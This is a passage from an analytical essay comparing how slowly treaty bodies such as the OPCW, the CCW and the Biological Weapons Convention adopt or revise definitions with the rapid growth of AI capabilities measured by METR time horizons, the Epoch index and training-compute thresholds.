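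In October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first formal proposal, which was to add two families of novichoks, including the one to which the Salisbury agent reportedly belonged. They defined each family very broadly, as a common core with four positions that could each hold a chain of up to ten carbon atoms. Leaving aside ring-shaped groups, there are 879 such chains. Two of the positions could hold a hydrogen atom instead, which gives 880 options for each. The other two are interchangeable, so together they allow 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. Each family therefore has 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion, possible structures.

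A chemist could not escape an entry this wide by making a chain slightly longer. But some of the chemicals it covers may not be very toxic, and Russia criticised the proposal for this. Russia also complained that adding only two families left too much out.

On 30 November 2018, Russia submitted its own proposal, with five groups of chemicals. The first two were narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal and covered just seven chemicals. The third was a single additional novichok. The fourth was carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth was 14 chemicals that some publications had described as novichoks. Including carbamates may have appealed to Russia partly because the list would then name products of American weapons research alongside Soviet ones.

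The Council approved the joint proposal by consensus in January 2019. Russia disassociated itself from the decision but did not block it. According to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*, this was the first time a Council member had done so. The Russian ambassador called the initiative politically motivated and said that the OPCW's staff had ignored more than 300 pages of Russian material on several hundred compounds.

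The Council considered Russia's proposal on 25 February. The OPCW's staff had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The criteria are whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used a chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the convention. Members were largely content with the other four groups, but Russia had submitted all five as a package. According to a Canadian diplomat quoted in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), Russia had refused to remove the fifth. The Council voted the package down. On 9 April, Russia challenged the Council's approval of the joint proposal and Burundi challenged the rejection of Russia's package, so both went to the November conference.

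### What broke the deadlock

At the end of April, Russia suggested talks with the three sponsors to merge the proposals into one compromise text. The sponsors refused and insisted that the conference decide on each proposal separately. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group of chemicals. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that Russia had recognised that other states would not support this group, given the staff's finding and the sponsors' refusal to merge the texts.

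The voting rule probably helped bring about this change. Russia could not stop the joint proposal if two-thirds of the voting members supported it, and a vote on its own package was likely to end in another defeat. The threat of a vote was credible because in June 2018 the parties had voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, despite opposition from several states. By giving up one group that few others wanted, Russia could get the other four onto the list.

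The sponsors also made concessions by accepting the carbamates, which had nothing to do with Salisbury, and allowing the conference to take the two decisions together. The chair adopted both on 27 November 2019, in seconds and to applause, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). On the same day, delegates failed to agree on the organisation's budget. Relations at the OPCW were still poor, so the agreement on novichoks does not seem to have depended on a general improvement in trust.

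### Starting the clock in 1992

Novichoks had been public knowledge long before the 407 days began. Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, described the Russian programme in the weekly Moscow News on 20 September 1992, a date given in The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested For Article*. The Baltimore Sun published a more technical account, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. By March 1994, the Congressional Record (1994) had reprinted an article that named Novichok and described it as eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal.

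| Start of the count | Until adoption | Until legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow News article, September 1992 | 27 years 2 months | 27 years 8 months |
| Convention enters into force, April 1997 | 22 years 7 months | 23 years 1 month |
| Mirzayanov's book with chemical structures, 2009 | About 10 years | About 11 years |
| Salisbury attack, March 2018 | Nearly 21 months | 27 months |
| Joint proposal, October 2018 | 407 days | 600 days |

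A list entry needs a chemical structure, which the early newspaper reports did not provide. Mirzayanov published structures only in his 2009 book, and other publications gave different ones. According to Kelle, the Scientific Advisory Board looked into the subject in 2011 and found nothing it could verify.

Costanzi and Koblentz report that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations, partly to protect their intelligence sources. The Salisbury attack weakened the case for secrecy because someone had now used one of the agents in a European city. It also left samples that independent laboratories could analyse for the OPCW.

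### What the parties left off the list

The new entries had gaps. They left out the fifth Russian group, though the OPCW's staff doubted that it belonged in Schedule 1. More seriously, neither proposal included another family of novichoks that Mirzayanov had described. The third Russian group became an entry for one chemical, so its close relatives could fall outside Schedule 1. Costanzi and Koblentz urged the parties to list both families in full and to survey the many carbamates that the new entry did not cover.

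These gaps soon mattered. In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that was not on the Schedules but combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

The general ban still covered the poisoning. In October 2021, the United Kingdom and 44 other states asked Russia to explain the poisoning under the convention's clarification procedure, which does not require the chemical to be listed. Russia replied within days with a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. Adding the agent to Schedule 1 would not have forced Russia to give a better answer.

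### Agreeing on the meaning of "law enforcement"

Agreeing on the meaning of a term in the convention took much longer than changing the list. Negotiators had left "law enforcement" vague, and in November 2014 Australia issued a paper to focus a long debate about whether the term covered spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The Council recommended an answer on 11 March 2021, and on 1 December the conference adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which such use does not count as law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The decision needed no ratification and set no waiting period, but it came seven years after Australia's paper. Article XV's deadlines did not apply, so the decision's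 supporters had to build a majority while no one was obliged to decide.

### What the combination achieves

Because the convention bans chemical weapons in general, a new weapon is illegal even if the list is slow to include it. If Schedule 1 had been the whole definition, the government behind the Salisbury attack could have argued that the treaty did not cover the chemical it used, and the parties would have had to add that chemical to the list before they could call the attack a breach. Instead, they could condemn the attack at once and take 600 days to settle the rules for declaration and inspection.

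The lists are still necessary because the general ban depends on purpose, which is hard to prove. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has declared a listed chemical without establishing what its owners planned to do with it. The very broad entries make this check harder for non-chemists. Kelle notes that officials who enforce the rules may be unable to tell from a chemical's structure whether it belongs to a listed family, and suggests they will need software.

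Delay also matters when the ban is already in force, because two years' notice of an inspection gives states time to remove what the inspectors would have seen. Former Soviet chemists have said that they developed novichoks at a research centre in Shikhany. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. States do not have to declare facilities that they dismantled before a new entry took effect, so Costanzi and Koblentz warned that Russia could avoid declaring Shikhany if it finished the demolition before June 2020.

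Red lines on AI conduct could use the same design, with a lasting ban on certain uses and a list of systems that developers must declare. That design would work less well for a ban on a capability. Owning chlorine is legal unless the owner intends to hurt people with it, but a ban on AI systems that can improve themselves would apply whatever the owner intended. The ban itself would therefore have to define those systems, and the definition would have to keep up with the technology.

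## Autonomous and biological weapons: conferences that decide by consensus

Since 2014, governments have been trying to define lethal autonomous weapons by what the machines can do. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons which injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention has been in force since 1983, but it does not contain the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", which belongs to a protocol that nobody has written yet. This case therefore shows how slowly states reach a first definition, whereas the chemical weapons parties were changing a list already in use.

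### How the CCW adds a protocol

The CCW's main text is mostly procedure. The restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a new one enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998.

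Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons probably had that majority by August 2026, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* (2026), whose author belonged to the US delegation until 2025. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself, so a single state could block it.

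### Twelve years of talks

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group is open to every party, and 80 to 100 governments usually attend. It has agreed on 11 guiding principles and several non-binding reports.

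At the 2021 review conference, the parties could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American delegate called this "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled nothing out.

The meeting schedule caused part of the delay. Until 2023, the group worked under one-year mandates with two one-week sessions each. At the end of the second week, the chair kept whatever every state accepted and dropped the rest, and much of the dropped work had to start again the next year. The parties then granted a three-year mandate, from 2024 to 2026, so that the group could keep working on a single draft, the rolling text. The group still had only six weeks of formal meetings in that period. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025, which set the dates for 2026, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

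More time would not necessarily have produced a stronger text. During one week in 2024, the chair presented four versions of the group's working definition, which it calls a characterisation, and most states seemed to find each version weaker than the last. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* adds that Panama and Costa Rica, which had been active in the talks, complained that the chair had left them out of his consultations. Because any state can veto the text, a chair has good reason to negotiate privately with the states most likely to do so.

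### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The table compares three versions and omits the drafts that the chair circulated between the second and the third. The first is from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the third is from the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. All three require that the system can act without human intervention.

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system can do |
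|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | Identify, select and engage a target |
| June 2026 | Weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" | Identify, select and engage a target |
| September 2026 | Weapons and technological components "operating together" | Identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |

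The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may extend the definition to much more equipment. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two may well operate together. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and attack a target may differ each time, so nobody can say in advance exactly what the "system" is. Sari thinks states might then have to conduct the legal reviews required for new weapons on equipment that is not a weapon.

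The chair said that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but that it avoided terms delegations understood differently. The change in wording probably helped him get agreement. But if the new wording ever enters a treaty, the same states that could not agree on "functionally integrated" will need to agree on what "operating together" means.

The word "lethal" caused a longer dispute. It is in the group's name and mandate, but some states wanted to limit the definition to lethal systems while others wanted to include non-lethal ones too. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement by the main campaign for a treaty, argued that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The September text includes loss of life in the definition.

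Before the report was adopted, the chair tried to clarify the paragraph by recording how the group understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a drone designed to disable vehicles would count if it could also kill the people inside. A system would also count if it chose its own targets within a category, such as a type of vehicle, but the chair distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation chosen by military personnel.

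Türkiye said at the same meeting that it regarded the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. So after twelve years the states have a common wording, but a government can accept it without treating it as a legal definition.

States also still disagree about how much human control to require. Most want to require "meaningful human control". The United States and others object that the phrase means different things to different states and is unsuitable as a binding rule. The mid-2026 draft instead called for "human judgment and control". It specified that this did not imply constant direct control and that the appropriate level depends on the circumstances, including where the weapon is used and what it can do.

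The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the group in August to keep a requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it, even with a stop button. The final report dropped the references to these qualities. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, which also lost its references to ethics and to design and development.

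The ICRC had also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, and an autonomous weapon may not detect the change. Earlier drafts included that rule, but the chair's July draft did not.

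Meanwhile, armies are using AI in ways that the definition does not cover. The peace research institute SIPRI noted that an earlier rolling text left out decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a human and which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The September wording covers systems that can act without intervention by their human operator, so it still seems to exclude software that only makes recommendations.

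### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties took the report to their Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Løvold favours a treaty, and he had to rely partly on what delegates told him because much of the drafting was done in private.

Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text not agreed. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

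On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand because the CCW is already a framework for protocols. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three, the draft had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

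The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist reports that the parties will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in leading the push for a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not lead to any binding instrument.

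Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but this support was not enough to overcome the objections. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 supporters in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The later figure also includes states that were only open to the idea, so the increase does not prove that 22 governments changed their minds.

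Some evidence supports the Swiss view. The 2021 mandate already required the group to "elaborate, by consensus", but only "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Under the 2023 mandate, the group had to produce elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, and under the new one it must produce the instrument itself. At this rate, though, the parties will have taken more than 14 years from the first expert meeting to produce a complete draft, and ratification would come after that.

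### Why keep consensus

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and all NATO members take part in the expert group. According to an article in Just Security, some of them would probably stay away from a new forum. Allies might then fight together under different rules, and international humanitarian law could split into competing versions. A definition written without the states that build the weapons might also be easy to agree on but have little effect on those weapons.

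The treaty against anti-personnel mines supports both sides of this argument. In 1996 the CCW parties could agree only to tighten their restrictions on mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they adopted one in September 1997, less than a year later. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

Deciding by consensus has kept the major powers talking about autonomous weapons, and they have formally agreed to the September wording, but the process has not obliged them to limit anything. The case for waiting is strongest if they will eventually accept rules that they would have rejected elsewhere. Russia's refusal even to negotiate in November makes that less plausible.

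### Biological weapons: a broad ban without a referee

The Biological Weapons Convention has had a working definition since it entered into force in 1975. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. Because this test is based on purpose and the convention has no list of agents to update, a newly engineered virus is covered as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention later adopted a similar test, though it also lists specific chemicals.

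At review conferences every five years, the parties record what Article I covers. In 1986 they agreed that it includes synthetic versions of natural toxins. In 1996 they recorded that using biological weapons is effectively a violation of the article, although its text mentions only developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and keeping them. In their 2006 declaration, they confirmed that the ban covers artificially created or altered agents and their components, whether they harm people, animals or plants.

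These agreed interpretations did not resolve the difficult cases. The New York Times revealed in September 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet in the late 1990s. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether this was lawful defensive research. A declaration that the ban covers every new agent could not have settled the dispute, because it concerned the purpose of a device.

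The convention has no standing body that can rule on such a question. States spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspection organisation, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The small support unit that the parties set up in 2006 organises meetings and helps governments but cannot interpret the treaty. A state with a complaint can call a consultative meeting or go to the UN Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022 over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The meeting ended without agreement, and the Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation.

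Even recording shared understandings depends on good relations between the parties. The 2001 conference broke up in a dispute over the abandoned protocol, and when delegates reconvened a year later, they adopted no declaration on the meaning of the articles. The 2022 conference did not adopt one either, so the last full declaration dates from 2016. Since then, scientists have developed AI tools that design new proteins. Article I probably covers any weapon made with them, but the parties have not said so in a full declaration. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

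### Proposals for a scientific review

The convention requires review conferences to take new science into account, but they are held five years apart, which is a long interval in biology. In 2011 the parties made scientific developments a regular item at their annual meetings, where delegates could discuss the subject but not take decisions. Several governments, including Russia's, wanted the 2016 review conference to create a permanent advisory body, but the conference agreed on neither that body nor a programme of work for the following years. In December 2017 the parties agreed on a programme that included yearly expert meetings on science but no permanent body.

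The 2022 review conference decided to develop two mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. It gave this task to a working group open to all parties, which also had to discuss compliance and verification, national laws, confidence-building, emergency assistance, and the convention's finances and organisation. Delegates disagreed about whether a small panel of selected experts, a committee open to every state, or a combination of the two should do the scientific reviews. A small panel could work faster, but an open committee would reassure governments that feared exclusion.

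The 2022 conference asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and by the next review conference at the latest. The group came close to agreeing on both mechanisms in December 2024 but did not reach consensus. At its sixth session, in August 2025, it worked through a broader draft by the chair, again without reaching agreement. That was two years and eight months after it received its mandate. A seventh session followed that December.

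Linking the two mechanisms gave countries that wanted more cooperation a reason to support the scientific review, but it also meant that a dispute about one could hold up both. Russia had also tied several proposals together at the OPCW, but it dropped the part others would not accept once it seemed likely to lose a vote. No state faces that risk in the biological working group, because the group decides by consensus.

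A scientific mechanism could help the parties notice new developments sooner. Under the proposals, it would advise them, but they would still need consensus to adopt any interpretation based on that advice.

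## The speed of AI progress set against the time treaty bodies take

The working group on biological weapons received its mandate in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 4 minutes. In August 2025, when the group ended its sixth session without agreement, GPT-5 could complete ones that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Both figures use a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

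### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed describing an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the system's probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

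log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a system can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon implies roughly even odds of success across two-hour tasks as a whole, but the odds vary from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator therefore cannot tell from a model's horizon whether it can do a particular dangerous task.

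### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models improved faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The length of the tasks AI models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

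Even specialists have underestimated this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By March she already considered these forecasts too cautious, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12.

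### How far to trust the trend

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the best models succeeded at most of those it had in the full set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

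Estimated human times were already a weakness. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR has published two sets of results, but they share 155 tasks, so one set cannot independently confirm the other (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

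In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of how much errors in the human times matter. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that might change the slope.

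Nguyen and Fithian also accept that growth has been exponential, but they doubt that equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks now available take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones will follow the same pattern.

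A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems with answers that a computer can check. AI companies can train models on such problems automatically, which is much harder for work where success is unclear or slow to appear. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

The November update included some of these less tidy tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on this kind of task too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above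 the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Results from inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their agents perform on real research work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. However, he reconstructed the benchmark horizons from another index instead of using METR's own measurements. Some tasks that staff assign may also be impossible, and a modest share of those would make an 80% success rate unreachable for any model.

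OpenAI's November figures also show rapid improvement in real work. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The length of task that AI can handle is thus much less certain than how fast that length is growing, and the comparison with treaty bodies needs only the growth rate. Naam's evidence casts some doubt on the rate too, so the calculations below use both a doubling time of 3.6 months and the older figure of seven months.

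### A second measure of progress

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, with high scores for models that do well on difficult tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5, or about 19 points a year. Epoch had estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

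Epoch AI chose the index's zero point and the size of its unit, so a score of 174 does not mean 16% more capable than 150. The index therefore has no doubling time, but it can show whether progress has sped up. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the index, METR's horizons and two other measures. Progress accelerated on three of the four, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools.

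The index and the horizons are not fully independent evidence, since both rely heavily on programming and similar checkable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Scores on a single benchmark can rise even faster. Epoch's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The rise took 14 months, about as long as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took to decide on novichoks.

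### Releases, use and hidden models

AI companies also release new models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The joint proposal on novichoks waited more than five months just for the next annual conference. More than a billion people use AI, so a new ability can spread widely before a treaty body next meets.

Treaty bodies would also learn of new AI abilities late. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, on 23 September, 47 days before the model became public. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. METR's chart covers only public models, so the most advanced systems appear on it after a delay.

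### The growth formula

If a quantity doubles every d months, it doubles t/d times in t months. It therefore grows by this factor:

growth factor = 2^(t/d)

The novichok change took effect 600 days, or 19.7 months, after states proposed it. If the length of the tasks the best AI system can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 5.5 times in that period and grow to about 45 times its original value (2^5.5 ≈ 45).

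| Treaty interval | Growth if d = 3.6 months | Growth if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 180-day wait before a change to the chemical lists binds | 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 407 days to decide on novichoks | 13 times | 4 times |
| 600 days until the novichok change took effect | 45 times | 7 times |
| 46 months of talks on theatre missile defences | 7,000 times | 95 times |

A change to the chemical lists takes about a year even when nobody objects. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, grows tenfold in that time. To keep that growth to fourfold between proposal and legal effect, a body would have to finish in 7.2 months. Even if task length doubled only once a year, far slower than any of METR's estimates, it would triple in 600 days.

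The factor of 7,000 illustrates how long 46 months is on this scale and is not a forecast. Multiplying a working week by 7,000 gives a task of about 140 years, and nobody can time a person on such a task. Small errors in the doubling time also compound over so many doublings. A doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months would give a factor of about 3,100, and one 10% shorter would give about 19,000. The doubling time has roughly halved in a few years, so there is little reason to expect it to stay fixed for the next four. Shortages of chips or money could slow progress, and AI systems that help with research could speed it up.

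### Fast and slow treaty decisions

The table collects the cases from the earlier sections. It leaves out export-control lists such as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which participating states update regularly without a treaty.

| Body and question | Decision rule | Decision time | Time to legal effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM commission: dismantling launchers | Both sides agree | 13 months from first session | 13 months | In force 1974 |
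| ABM commission: radar tests "in an ABM mode" | Both sides agree | Almost 4 years | Almost 4 years | In force 1978 |
| ABM commission: air-defence equipment at test ranges | Both sides agree | Unknown | Same day as decision | In force 1985 |
| ABM commission, then SALT II talks: "heavy" missiles | Both sides agree | More than 4 years | Never | Definition in a treaty that never took effect |
| ABM parties: space-based defences using new technology | Both sides agree | No joint decision | Never | United States dropped its new reading after nearly 8 years |
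| ABM commission: theatre missile defences | All participants agree | 46 months | Never | Signed but not brought into force |
| Parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe: naval units | Consensus | About 7 months | Not established | Soviet pledge to count the equipment |
| Parties to the convention on protecting nuclear material: domestic use and storage | Amendment, then ratification | Unknown | Almost 11 years after adoption | In force 2016 |
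| OPCW: novichoks | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | 407 days | 600 days | In force 2020 |
| OPCW: meaning of "law enforcement" | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails | 7 years | 7 years | Adopted by vote in 2021 |
| CCW: autonomous weapons | Consensus | 12 years | None | Common wording, no treaty |
| Biological Weapons Convention: scientific review | Consensus | Unresolved after 2 years 8 months | None | No agreement by August 2025 |

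The number of parties explains little of the difference in speed, since two governments sometimes took longer than 193. The veto matters more, though removing it is not enough to ensure a quick decision. The two OPCW decisions were made under the same voting rule, yet one took more than six times as long. The faster decision changed a list, while the slower one settled a principle, which is the best evidence in the table that lists are easier to change. Negotiators can narrow or drop a list entry to reach a deal, as Russia did when it dropped its fifth group of chemicals. It is harder to compromise on whether police may spray people with drugs that affect the brain. The novichok proposal also had fixed deadlines and followed the Salisbury attack, so the type of question cannot account for the whole difference.

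Military stakes were high in most of the slowest cases, including heavy missiles, theatre defences and autonomous weapons. The dispute over naval units was an exception, because the Soviet Union gave way within seven months over equipment it clearly wanted to keep.

A shock can help or hinder agreement. The Salisbury attack helped bring about a decision, while Iraq's missile attacks in 1991 raised the stakes of the later talks on theatre defences.

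These 12 cases were chosen because they left records and illustrate different procedures. Half come from one treaty between two rivals. Disputes get written about more than routine decisions do, so the sample probably makes treaty bodies look slower than they usually are. An average calculated from these cases would be misleading, and they don't show that any single factor is decisive.

### Which definitions age fastest

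A treaty body's slowness matters more for some definitions than for others. An AI red line could be defined by the computing power used to train a model, a test score, a capability described in words, or how people use the system.

A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26, as does New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. Anyone with the training records can apply such a limit, and developers can estimate before training whether they will exceed it.

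The group of models above a fixed limit on training compute changes over time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) calculates that the training compute of leading models doubled about every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, growth covers the tenfold gap between the European and American limits in less than 18 months. If states proposed a limit equal to the training compute of the largest current model and took 600 days to bring it into force, the largest model by then would use 13 times the limit.

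By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It projected about ten above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of these numbers are estimates, because companies rarely publish their training compute. The total can only rise, because a model's training compute never decreases.

A fixed limit on training compute gradually comes to cover ordinary models. It can also miss dangerous ones, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less training. Companies now use more computing power when a model answers questions, which the limit does not count. A treaty body can easily change the number, but it would have to do so often, and changing it does not help if training compute is a poor measure of danger.

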